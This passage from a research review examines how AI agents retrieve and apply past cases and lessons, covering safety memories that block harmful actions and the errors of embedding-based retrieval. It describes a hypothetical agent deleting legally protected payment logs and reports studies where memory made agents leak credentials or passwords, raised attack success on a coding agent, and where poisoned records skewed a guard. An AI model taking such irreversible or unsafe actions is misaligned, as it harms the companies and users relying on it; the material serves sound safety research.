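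ReasoningBank raised the average by 2.2 points in these tests, well below the gains Ouyang and colleagues reported. The comparison isn't exact, because Lee and colleagues built each memory once and didn't let it grow during the test. They also drew each memory from only 38 to 54 training runs, so WikiTrace could fit every lesson into the prompt. A company with years of incidents would have to search for the relevant lessons, and the search could miss them.

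On the crafting and science tasks, the agent scored higher with lessons from failed runs than with lessons from successful ones, and highest with both. But without links, lessons from failed runs alone produced the highest regression rates, 9.3 percent on crafting and 9.4 percent on science. Links reduced these rates to 7.1 and 8.9 percent.

### Waiting until something goes wrong

Lessons from failures may do less harm if the agent sees them only when it needs them. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sentry* against choosing lessons at the start of a task, because whether a lesson applies can depend on what has happened by a particular step. For example, "if repeated searches find nothing, broaden the query" applies only after several searches have failed, and nobody knows at the start whether they will. An agent that carries this advice throughout the task has to keep judging whether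 it applies.

In one example, an agent in a simulated online store had three such rules from earlier tasks. It found a product that matched the request but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. The rules came from ACE, a system that keeps a growing playbook of advice in the agent's prompt. When Ji and colleagues removed the lessons about failures from the playbook, the average reward in the store rose from 0.335 to 0.391.

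Sentry, their own system, retrieves such lessons only when it detects certain failures. At each step, a monitor built on the same language model checks the current action and the last five steps. If the action is invalid, the monitor asks the agent for a valid one. If the agent is repeating itself without making progress or making claims that its observations don't support, the monitor names the type of failure, retrieves up to five lessons for that type, and uses them to guide the next step. It then reviews the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

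Ji and colleagues tested several versions on the store and on Mind2Web Replay, a set of recorded web tasks. The agent built its memory on 50 tasks and then attempted 50 new ones.

| Version | Store: average reward | Web tasks: share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Monitor, but no stored lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Monitor that retrieves lessons after a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
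| The same, with all lessons also in view throughout | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Monitor that retrieves lessons and keeps adding new ones | 0.495 | 0.729 |

Keeping every lesson in view canceled more than half of the improvement that saved lessons had brought in the store. The timing of the intervention matters too. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether the agent needed help, it did worse in the store than with no help.

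They also measured the effect of single interventions by copying the agent's state at 200 points and continuing from each point once with help and once without. The run with help got a better final score in 74 pairs, the same score in 101 and a worse one in 25.

Lee and colleagues' agent improved even though it had every lesson in view from the start. Its lessons also covered how to carry out a task, and each included a note on when it applied. Ji and colleagues ran their comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that may be worse at ignoring irrelevant advice. Both studies still found that lessons about failures can mislead an agent when it doesn't need them.

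Waiting for visible trouble can also miss harmful actions. In Case B, deleting the payment log was a valid action that freed the disk, so a monitor that checks for loops and invalid commands would probably have allowed it. The agent needs a lesson about legal retention before it deletes anything. These scores all measure completed tasks, and an agent can complete more tasks without becoming safer.

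### Does seeing a past failure prevent it or prompt it?

A record of a failure necessarily mentions the failed action, and language models tend to copy text from their prompts. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested which effect is stronger. The study takes an action that will fail and measures how likely a model is to choose it, first before any attempt ($P_{\text{before}}$) and then once the transcript includes the action and the resulting error message ($P_{\text{after}}$). The logarithm of the ratio gives a score:

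$$G = \log \frac{P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{after}}}$$

A positive $G$ means the record makes the model less likely to repeat the failed action. $G$ was negative for all six small models in the study. When the models chose among four actions, the record raised their average probability of repeating the failed one from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment to separate the effect of the action's text from the effect of the verdict. The text's presence in the transcript accounted for 83 percent of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the action made no difference, but replacing the action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the effect.

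Gumaan had chosen actions that the models were unlikely to take anyway. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), Gumaan found that a record of failure in board games and puzzles made unlikely moves more likely but likely moves less likely. Models still repeated 38 percent of the failed moves they had been likely to play. The effect varied between models, and it appeared for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game.

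An agent's own mistakes are usually actions it was inclined to take, so a record of them may discourage it somewhat from repeating them. A retrieved case could be riskier, because it might describe a mistake the agent would never have made on its own. Neither study tested this. Both used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and put the failure in the same transcript as the next attempt. Memento gives its much larger planner both failed and successful plans, and the retrieved plans still help overall, though Zhou and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the failed ones separately.

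Describing the failure is still an easy precaution. For Case B, the record could describe how the agent deleted legally protected logs that it should have archived, without including the command it used.

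## When does retrieving past fixes make an agent safer?

Researchers have to count harms, such as crashes, broken objects or leaked payment details, to find out whether stored cases make an agent safer. The earliest study in this report that does this predates language-model agents by about a decade.

### Acting alone only near a known case

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) is about programs that learn by trying actions and collecting rewards. This is a bad way to learn to fly a helicopter, because the program has to crash to learn what causes crashes. García and Fernández gave their program, PI-SRL, a case base and a *baseline policy*, which is an existing controller that does the task safely but not very well.

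Each case holds a state $s_i$ (for a car, its position and angle), the action taken there, and an estimate of the reward that follows. In a new state $s$, the program measures the distance $d$ to every stored state and applies a risk function:

$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_i d(s, s_i) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

"Risk" here means unfamiliarity, so the program doesn't need a list of dangerous states. When the risk is 0, the program acts on the nearest case. When it is 1, the baseline policy takes over until the program is back in a familiar state.

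The threshold $\theta$ sets how far the current state can be from a stored state for the program to still use the stored action. If $\theta$ is too large, the program treats unfamiliar states as known and may crash. If it is too small, the program keeps handing control to the baseline policy and has to store an enormous number of cases. García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between consecutive states under the baseline policy.

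The program starts with an empty case base, so the baseline policy chooses every action at first. The program stores a new case whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state. In a simulated parking task, it chose nearly every action from its stored cases after 40 to 50 trials. It then made small random changes to the stored actions and kept the changes that worked better.

With small changes, the car had no collisions in 500 trials. Larger changes earned the highest reward but caused an average of 78.8 collisions. In a helicopter simulation, the program never crashed at the low and medium settings. A simpler program that stored every step of 100 baseline flights, about 600,000 cases, crashed continually. García and Fernández think the simpler program's small errors added up until it reached states far from any stored case, where it still copied the nearest case.

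The results also depended on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández made the steering less precise, the car kept hitting the wall even with no random changes. The program used the same cases, but their actions no longer had the effects they'd had when it stored them.

The method relies on similar situations having similar safe actions, which *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls local generalization. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) cites a proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without this property, even under some otherwise favorable assumptions. In its example of how the property can fail, the danger jumps once a spot is larger than 3 millimeters, but a program that compares sizes would treat spots of 2.9 and 3.1 millimeters as nearly identical. The same problem arises with payment logs on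 the days just before and after their legal retention period ends.

### Blocking commands that resemble past accidents

PI-SRL stores actions that were safe. A memory can also store accidents to stop an agent from causing similar ones. *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026) describes such a memory, built for a wheeled robot that takes its commands from a language model.

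Each record contains the command, the scene, the harm and the time. A single record, such as one of "push vase" leading to breakage, is enough to block a similar command later. The system also condenses recurring patterns into general rules, each with a response and a confidence score, such as "fragile + push → block (0.92)". Over 200 interactions, it condensed 78 records into 12 rules.

Before the robot acts, the system compares the command and the scene with its memory, using a graph of the objects in the scene and a model that can compare images with text. In one example, a command to push a glass vase matched a stored hazard with a score of 0.91. The system blocked the command and prompted the language model again, and the robot went around the vase.

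| Method | Safety rate | Tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Safety memory | 94% | 97% | 3% |

The memory was safer than the fixed rules and interfered less often. But the test covered only 50 scenarios and one type of robot, and the memory started with only ten violations. If each scenario counted once, 94 percent would be 47 out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be from 84 to 98 percent. Zhao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

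### Testing a new rule before using it

A lesson drawn from an accident can be wrong or too broad, so in *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) test each lesson before it takes effect. Their software checks every action an agent proposes against fixed constraints, such as a minimum price, and against learned rules that can't relax those constraints.

In the main experiment, an agent sold goods to simulated buyers. Some buyers tried to get payment details out of it, take over its role or waste its time. When a language model judged that the seller had broken the policy, the software prompted a model to find the earliest visible cause and write a rule. Each rule has a trigger, a scope (general or specific to one task) and a response (warn, revise, block or escalate to a higher authority). One rule blocks any message that invites the buyer to pay through a named account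 on an outside payment app, even if the seller calls the account "verified".

The software then ran three hostile and three ordinary negotiations with and without the new rule. To pass, the rule had to stop at least one violation, let none through and block no additional harmless steps. It also had to either block more violations or preserve the number of successful tasks. Only three of 26 rules passed, and all three concerned privacy. One sensible-sounding rule that was rejected told the seller to refuse unverified claims of authority, but it stopped no violations in its test.

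Shi and colleagues then tried the rules on 60 new buyers, 45 of them hostile, with Alibaba's Qwen-plus model as the seller.

| Rules in force | Hostile negotiations with a violation | Ordinary negotiations with a needless block | All negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraints only | 57.0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| Also the three tested rules | 31.1% | 0% | 83.9% |
| Also one version of all 26 rules | 28.9% | 13.3% | 77.8% |

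The three tested rules prevented almost as many violations as the full set, without the full set's needless blocks in ordinary negotiations. This is only weak evidence for the selection test, because the full set's rate of needless blocks ranged from 0 to 26.7 percent across three repeats. The three rules also reduced the number of deals, but many of the lost deals would have involved a violation. Negotiations ended in a deal with no violation and no needless block 54.4 percent of the time without the rules and 57.8 percent of the time with them, a difference within the margin of error.

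When a Claude model played both buyer and seller, the same three rules reduced the violation rate from 52.8 to 25.0 percent. In both experiments, the seller had instructions to give in to improper requests, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary sales agent would misbehave.

In a separate test, an agent ordering stock for a shop placed a duplicate order. The software used this one failure to derive a rule that blocks an order if the same product from the same supplier is still on its way. On two new products, the agent placed a duplicate order in all 12 risky cases without the rule and in none with it. All 12 ordinary orders went through.

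### What the successes depended on

The duplicate orders were easy to catch because they recurred in a form the software could recognize, with the same product, the same supplier and an order still pending. The rule could still miss a duplicate placed with a different supplier. Attempts to take over the seller's role were much harder to stop, and all 14 rules written against them failed the test.

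A good description can make a hazard recognizable in more situations. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a memory that screens requests to language models and labels each hazard by the method of manipulation rather than the topic. A memory trained on one method kept 87 to 88 percent of its accuracy score when they tested it on other methods.

The memory also needs reliable feedback. In a simulator, it is clear whether a helicopter has crashed, and a simple program can check records for duplicate orders. The sales experiment used a Qwen model both to judge violations and to apply the rules, so the two steps may have shared blind spots. A model's judgment can still be good enough. When Choi and colleagues replaced their reviewing model's verdicts with the correct answers, the accuracy score on one benchmark changed by at most 1.6 points. But in those tests the harm was visible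 in the text, unlike in Case B.

A memory of accidents also contains no warning about a kind of accident that has never happened, unless someone thinks to add one. Developers can safely cause many accidents in a simulator, but only if the simulator includes the hazard.

Errors in matching have opposite effects in PI-SRL and in the two systems that store hazards:

| | PI-SRL | Robot memory and learned sales rules |
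|---|---|---|
| What the store holds | Actions that were safe | Hazards |
| What happens after a match | The program uses the stored action | The software steps in, usually with a block |
| What happens without a match | The baseline policy takes over | The action goes ahead, subject to any fixed constraints |
| Which error is dangerous | A false match | A missed match |

When an agent checks its situation against a store of hazards, a false match usually causes only a needless stop, but the agent misses hazards unlike any in the store. PI-SRL has a safe default for unfamiliar situations, but a false match can cause a crash. An agent could combine the two approaches by acting alone only when its situation resembles a safe case and matches no known hazard. None of these studies tested that combination, and the agent would probably ask for help often.

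Stopping isn't always safe either. A helicopter can't simply stop in midair. On the payments server, blocking the deletion would save the logs but leave the disk full, and payments might then fail. The agent needs a safe alternative, such as archiving the logs.

Shi and colleagues ran a separate test, with 50 hostile buyers and only fixed constraints, to measure how much it can help to replace a bad offer instead of only blocking it. When the software blocked bad offers, 60 percent of negotiations ended in a valid deal. When it replaced each bad offer with an acceptable one, for example by raising the price to the minimum, 94 percent did. Neither version let any violations through.

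### Vetoing an action or suggesting one

The robot memory and the sales rules mainly block actions the agent has already proposed. Most memories in language-model agents instead guide the agent's choice of action, so a bad match can lead it to take a harmful action it wouldn't otherwise have taken.

Suppose an agent without memory would act harmfully in a share $h$ of situations. A veto memory blocks a share $c$ of the harmful actions and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If stopping does no harm and the agent doesn't respond with something worse, then

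$$\text{harm} = h(1-c), \qquad \text{needless stops} = (1-h)f$$

The harm can't exceed $h$, however bad the matching is. For a memory that suggests actions, gain $g$ and regression $r$ work as before, with harmful actions in place of failed tasks:

$$\text{harm} = h(1-g) + (1-h)r$$

This can be greater than $h$. If an agent acts harmfully 2 percent of the time, $c$ and $g$ are both 50 percent, and $f$ and $r$ are both 2 percent, the veto memory reduces harm to 1 percent and needlessly stops the agent in about 2 percent of situations. The memory that suggests actions raises harm to almost 3 percent, even though it corrects half of the harmful actions.

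Experiments with language-model agents show a similar pattern. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compared memories of refused requests, memories of completed tasks and a mixture of the two. Every model tested carried out the fewest harmful requests when its memory held only refusals, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Memories of completed tasks made the agents less safe, and the mixture fell in between. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), attacks on a coding agent succeeded 0.6 percent of the time before it built up a memory and 20.6 percent afterward.

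Memory can make an agent less safe even without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that writes a script to check a system's health and saves a note on how to run it. Later a user asks for the check, and the assistant follows its note and exposes login credentials. To separate the effect of memory from changes in the work, the researchers gave agents the same requests with copies of their memory saved at different times, and with no memory. The agents with memory committed more violations, and the rate tended to rise as the memory grew.

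A past success can mislead an agent because it may include an unsafe step that caused no trouble at the time. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), agents followed stored workflows to finish a task even when that meant sharing passwords or forwarding financial details. Case A carries the same risk because the engineer approved the deletion on a server that held no protected logs.

Choi and colleagues tested a veto memory by adding false records directly to it, equal to 20 percent of its contents. Records that marked harmless requests as dangerous raised the rate of needless refusals from 10.8 to 32.1 percent. Records that marked dangerous requests as harmless had almost no effect. The share of harmful requests that got through never exceeded 2.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent before.

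A veto memory loses some of this protection if its records can also grant permission. In Choi and colleagues' system, each record describes a hazard and similar requests that the guard should allow. Learning from these pairs reduced needless refusals on agent tasks from 26.2 to 6.3 percent. But a badly written exception could let a harmful request through, just as a bad suggestion could.

Advice from memory can improve safety when the lessons are about hazards and the feedback is good. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined advice with vetoes. After each task, their system updated its safety instructions, its stored lessons, its procedures, its permission limits and its policy for acting on a separate guard model's warnings. They then froze the system and tested it on 300 new tasks, many of which included attacks.

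| Protection | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.67% | 18.67% |
| Guard model alone | 24.33% | 23.00% |
| Guard model and learned safety system | 7.67% | 80.00% |

The agent probably completed more tasks because attacks no longer diverted it. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the advice and how much from the vetoes. The system also learned from the benchmarks' evaluation of each task, which is better feedback than most deployed agents get.

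## Why does an agent retrieve cases that only look similar?

Most searches of a case base rely on *surface similarity*, meaning similar wording, objects or setting. Whether an old fix will work depends on *structural similarity*, meaning similar causes and relations that determine which action is right. The two usually occur together, but not when the build server's disk fills up with protected records. That problem looks like Case A, but the fact that determines the right action is the one in Case B. People also tend to remember cases that look similar, and psychologists have measured how often they do.

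### What people recall and what they judge sound

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would leave the tumor unharmed. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumor. Of 50 students who saw only the puzzle, 8 percent found this solution.

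Other students first memorized three stories. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads are mined and a large force would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they converge on the fortress. Twelve students were given a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved the puzzle. Only three of the 15 without a hint solved it, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that just one of those three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well.

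In another experiment, students read only the fortress story, and 43 percent solved the puzzle before any hint. The total rose to 76 percent after a hint. Pedone (2001) summarizes these experiments and a second set from 1983 in round figures: about 10 percent solve the puzzle with no story, 30 percent solve it with one, and roughly another 50 percent solve it after a hint.

A precedent can also suggest a bad answer. In one experiment, students proposed their own ways to take the fortress before they saw the medical puzzle. Among those who suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, 42 percent later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 14 percent of the other students. Spreading out the radiation doesn't work, because the healthy tissue still receives as much of it as the tumor. The students may not have believed in the idea, since they were told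 to write down every idea they had.

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) measured recall and judgment separately. Students read 32 short stories. About a week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any of the original stories that came to mind. In one of the originals, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk offers him feathers for his arrows, and the hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again.

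One new version kept the plot but changed the characters. In it, a country survives an attack by its neighbor, offers to sell the neighbor computers, and wins a promise of peace. Another version kept the characters but changed the plot. In that one, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later kills her with a bolt fitted with them. Separate groups of students rated each pair of stories for similarity and for soundness, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other.

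| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) | Similarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Characters, with a different plot | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Plot, with different characters | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Only the separate events | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Students' recall of a story depended almost entirely on shared characters, and the soundness of the match on shared plot. They recalled far fewer of the stories with the same plot, even though they rated those as more similar than the stories with the same characters. So a person who sees both candidates side by side will usually pick the better one, but may never recall it on their own.

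This finding conflicted with the assumption of many designers of case-based programs that people file memories under goals and causes, much as CHEF filed its warnings. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues recall that the field reacted with skepticism and shock. Hammond, who designed CHEF, suggested another explanation: familiar characters might lead readers to imagine the familiar plot, which would then trigger the memory. Gentner and her coauthors tested this with stories that had the same kinds of characters as the originals but different events and plots. These stories still brought back 17 percent of the originals, compared with 7 percent for stories that had the same events and plots but new characters.

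Experts are better than novices at both recalling useful problems and rejecting misleading ones. Gentner and colleagues describe a 1988 study in which Laura Novick gave mathematicians and novices a problem, along with earlier ones to draw on. Both groups often thought first of an earlier problem that only looked similar, but the experts dropped it sooner. Other work by Novick found that experts are also more likely to recall a structurally similar problem.

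Laboratory experiments may underestimate people's ability to retrieve useful cases, because they usually show people the solution before the problem it applies to. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people relevant clues after they had tried a problem and failed, and found that they used the clues without being told to. Gick and Holyoak had earlier tried something similar with the tumor puzzle and found no benefit, so the effect may depend on the task.

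*Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports that drawing an abstract pattern out of examples also helps people recall past events with the same structure. An agent's case base could store such a pattern alongside the details of each case. For Case B, the pattern might be "the files taking up the space are ones that someone has a duty to keep".

### How a fast first search loses the right case

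In *MAC/FAC* ("many are called but few are chosen"), Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) describe a program that reproduces the gap between recall and judgment. A fast first stage compares the new situation with everything in memory, and a slower second stage examines the few candidates that pass.

The program represents a story as a set of statements, such as "the hunter attacks the hawk" or "this event caused that one". The first stage counts how often each relation or property occurs in each story, then compares the two stories' counts by cosine similarity, as language-model agents do with embeddings. It ignores how the statements fit together, so the score is the same whether the hunter attacks the hawk or the hawk attacks the hunter. The program passes the best-scoring story, and any others that score within 10 percent of it, to the next stage.

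The second stage lines up the two stories by pairing each object in one with a single object in the other. It can match two statements only if the objects in them also match. It favors large, connected systems of relations, such as chains of cause and effect. Given the solar system and the atom, it pairs the Sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, because in both a light body revolves around a heavy one that attracts it. Running this comparison on every item in a large memory would take too long.

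In one test, the program's memory held nine of the original stories and nine distractors. When a new story shared only its plot with an original, that original passed the first stage in six of nine cases. All six also passed the second stage, so the three misses all happened in the first.

A harder test put four variants of each story into memory. The variant with the same plot but different characters passed the first stage for only three of the nine stories, and for two of those it also passed the second. The variant with the same characters but a different plot passed the first stage for seven stories and the second for four. On its own, the second stage normally ranks a shared plot above shared characters. It returned more variants with a different plot because it could select only from those that had passed the first stage.

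The same thing happens when a language model reorders search results. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) calls the problem bounded recall, because the model can't promote a document that the first search left out. The paper focuses on "bridge" documents, which contribute to the reasoning but aren't directly relevant to the original question. The company's retention policy would be one for the query "build server, disk full". The paper's system searches again partway through the task, guided by the model's plan.

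Some agent memories now have two stages as well. *Hippo* (2026) describes one that retrieves a list of candidates by embedding and then has the agent select those that apply to the task. On recorded web tasks for which the memory held a matching experience, its selection rate was 75.2 percent. A longer first list is less likely to miss the right case, and the second stage can shorten it again, so the extra candidates needn't clutter the agent's instructions. Such clutter seems to have hurt ReasoningBank when it retrieved lessons from several past tasks.

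### The most similar case may be the wrong one to adapt

Even a search that measured similarity perfectly could return an unhelpful case, because a similar problem may have a solution that is hard to adapt. In the 1990s, Smyth and Keane's *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design* tested a search that looks directly for adaptable cases. Their program, Déjà Vu, wrote control software for vehicles that carry steel coils around a mill.

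The program had a set of routines for altering old solutions. Each one came with a description of the change it could make, such as turning a one-speed journey into a two-speed one. The search used these descriptions in three steps:

1. It found the stored cases with features that some routine could change to fit the new problem.
2. It matched each case with the new problem, dropped any case that left part of the problem uncovered, and estimated the work that the remaining changes would take.
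3. It checked for side effects. For example, a faster vehicle uses more power and might run out before it arrives. The search then chose the case with the least work overall.

Smyth and Keane compared this with an ordinary similarity search on 45 problems. The similarity search found the most adaptable case 70 percent of the time when all the stored cases came from one track layout, but only 12 percent of the time when the memory held 120 cases from eight layouts. It kept choosing cases from the new problem's layout because the vehicles and locations matched exactly, even though cases from other layouts were often easier to adapt. An agent that prefers Case A because it happened on the same server makes the same mistake.

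Adaptation-guided retrieval found the most adaptable case every time in both tests. The perfect score slightly overstates the method's accuracy, since the search and the measure of adaptability presumably relied on the same knowledge. But the whole program also solved the problems in less than half the time.

Déjà Vu needed a lot of work to adapt a solution, and if it had no routine for a change, that was a sign that the case didn't fit. A language model can rewrite almost any fix for almost any server, so extra work no longer reveals a poor choice of case. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, notes that most memory systems supply past experience without testing whether its actions and assumptions still hold.

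### Scoring Case A against Case B

The weighted sum from the beginning of this report shows how an agent retrieves the wrong precedent. Suppose the software describes every incident by four features, each with a weight of 1.

| Feature | New problem | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Disk full | Match | Match |
| Task | Free up space | Match | Match |
| Kind of file | Logs | Match | Match |
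| Machine | Build server | Match | No match (payments server) |

Case A scores 4/4 and Case B scores 3/4, so the agent retrieves Case A and deletes the logs.

The agent could also compare a fifth feature, whether the law protects any of the files. It does in the new problem and in Case B, but not in Case A. Each case now matches the new problem on four of the five features, so with equal weights they tie at 4/5. If legal protection has a weight of 3 and the other features each have a weight of 1, Case A scores 4/7 and Case B scores 6/7, so the agent correctly retrieves Case B.

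More generally, if legal protection has weight $w$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Similarity}(A) = \frac{4}{4+w}, \qquad \mathrm{Similarity}(B) = \frac{3+w}{4+w}$$

and Case B wins whenever $w$ is greater than 1. That threshold rises with every incidental detail in the record. If Case A also matches the new problem on the operating system, the team in charge and the time of day, and Case B doesn't, then $w$ has to be greater than 4. A more detailed record can therefore make the search worse.

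Giving the deciding feature more weight doesn't help if the description of the new problem leaves that feature out. Suppose the agent searches before it has looked inside the files, so the new problem has no entry for legal protection. If the software counts a missing entry as a mismatch, Case A scores $4/(4+w)$ and Case B scores $3/(4+w)$, so Case A wins at any weight. If the software fills the gap with "no", a heavier weight makes the result worse by widening Case A's lead. At a weight of 3, Case A scores 7/7 and Case B scores 3/7.

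Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues point out that the easiest features to record aren't necessarily the ones that matter. For example, every disk alert names the machine, but someone has to look up whether the law protects a file. The agent could look this up before it searches for similar cases, if its designers knew that legal status was worth checking.

Smyth and Keane accept that better weights would improve an ordinary similarity search. But they object that tuning the weights takes trial and error, and that good weights only indirectly encode what the designer already knows about adapting cases. The weight of 3 above, for example, came from knowing the right answer.

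### What text embeddings respond to

Several recent studies have tested whether embedding searches follow structure when the wording points elsewhere.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, disguised math problems to test whether embedding models could still match them with their originals. Under the heaviest disguise, neither of two production models ever ranked the right problem first, although it was nearly always in the top ten. In at least 95 percent of the misses, the problem ranked first shared more wording with the query than the right one did.

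The same study used records of agents' actions, which are closer to a case base. When the right match had to involve a different object from the query, the models did about as well as random choice. When it had to involve a different object and a different receptacle, all three models tested did worse than chance. A second stage could correct the math search results by reordering the top ten, but here it would have far fewer good candidates to choose from.

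*MathNet* (2026) reports a similar weakness on a larger scale. For each of 15,000 problems, embedding models searched a collection of 117,088 for mathematically equivalent ones. The best models ranked an equivalent problem first only about 5 percent of the time.

A search may also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) tested embeddings on short statements about the work done by an idealized heat engine. Some were different wordings of the correct relationship, and others were different wordings of the same misconception. The embeddings grouped the statements by surface features rather than by whether the physics was correct. In a case base, a good fix and a bad one could likewise have similar embeddings because they use the same words.

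Negation is a related difficulty, since "delete the logs" and "do not delete the logs" differ by only two words. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) extended a search benchmark with documents edited to support the opposite of an original claim. It then scored how well the top 20 results covered the relevant claims, giving more credit for new information near the top. The score fell by 0.083 for ordinary keyword search and by 0.140 to 0.146 for two embedding models.

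Part of that difference arose because the embedding models started from higher scores. In relative terms, the keyword search lost 17 percent and the two embedding models lost 22 and 25 percent. On a simpler measure of coverage, the relative losses were almost equal. All three methods had trouble with the contradicting documents, so an agent could find the record that recommends an action and miss the one that forbids it.

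Engineers can train an embedding model on near-misses, pairs of texts with similar wording and different meanings. But *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) found that such training makes the model worse at searching in general.

Describing the case better may be an easier remedy. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) tested seven embedding models on finding analogies for a concept. The models did consistently better when the query listed the concept's parts as well as its name, while adding general background had mixed effects. For the full disk, this suggests adding who needs the files and why to the query, rather than a longer history of the server.

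### Evidence that models do represent structure

Embeddings capture some of a story's structure. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) used them to compare each of 18 stories with a true analogy and a false one. The true analogy was closer to the story 78 percent of the time, not far below people's accuracy of 84.7 percent. But the two similarity scores were often nearly the same, and the errors came on different stories from the ones people found hard.

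Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared how language models arrange their internal representations of very different subjects. They found that the arrangements consistently reflect the kind of complex similarities between relationships that analogies depend on. A model may therefore represent these similarities even when a search fails to use them. A cosine score reduces the comparison of two whole texts to a single number, so shared names and settings can outweigh a shared cause.

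Capable models are much better at judging structure when they can read the candidates. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, used stories that illustrate proverbs. Given one story, a system had to rank others so that those with the same proverb came first, even when their characters and settings differed. Scores range from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

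| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of representations from a Llama 3 model | 0.32 |
| Small Llama 3 models, prompted to rate 20 candidates | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted in the same way | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted in the same way | 0.82 |

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model, because the cosine scores came from a much smaller model that wasn't built for search. Prompting the small models barely helped, so reading the candidates helps only a model that can understand them. Still, the strong models resemble the students who read the hawk stories. They can recognize a sound match when shown one, but they are shown only the cases that a low-effort search retrieves.

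### When a bad match does no harm

Poor retrieval doesn't always lead to poor answers. Rashid and Kellis gave a model 210 questions, once with the best possible retrieved examples and once with deliberately bad ones, and found no significant difference in accuracy. When the model finished its answer within the length limit, it already got 97 to 100 percent of the questions right, so better examples could hardly improve its accuracy.

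Unlike most math problems, the alert about the full disk doesn't contain all the information needed to resolve it, so even a strong model could delete the protected records if it retrieved Case A and never opened the files.

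## What happens when a sound lesson is applied outside its scope?

An agent can also go wrong after reading the right case. Suppose it has learned from Case B to archive payment logs instead of deleting them. In Case C, the company's privacy policy requires it to delete the expired logs. If the agent archives them too, it breaks the policy by following a correction that was right when the engineer gave it.

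Applying a correction outside its scope is called overgeneralization. It can happen without anyone deceiving the agent, although an attacker can also widen a correction's scope on purpose. Overgeneralization caused some of the failures that Lee and colleagues examined, but in those tests the agent only failed a task. Liang and colleagues set up situations in which the same mistake would send money to the wrong account or hide a security hole.

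### Where the scope gets lost

Besides $\mathrm{sc}(H)$, the set of situations in which a history $H$ warrants what the agent learned from it, Liang and colleagues define two sets for a memory $m$ formed from that history:

- $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the situations that the memory covers as worded
- $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$, the situations in which the agent $\pi$ acts on the memory

An agent overgeneralizes at writing when its note covers situations that the history doesn't warrant:

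$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

Suppose the agent acts on the note in a situation $x$ outside $\mathrm{sc}(H)$. If $x$ is in $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent followed a note that was too broad. If $x$ is also outside $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent applied the note more broadly than it was written, which is overgeneralization at reading.

Suppose that after Case B the agent writes "on payments servers, archive old logs instead of deleting them". The engineer's reason justifies archiving any logs that the law protects, on any machine.

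| Logs on the full disk | Does the correction warrant archiving? | Does the note cover them? | If the agent archives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected logs, payments server | Yes | Yes | The agent is right |
| Expired logs, payments server | No | Yes | The note was too broad |
| Ordinary logs, build server | No | No | The agent stretched the note |
| Protected logs, build server | Yes | No | The agent is right, but the note was too narrow |

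Making the agent follow its notes to the letter wouldn't be enough, because the right action sometimes requires going beyond their wording, as the bottom row shows.

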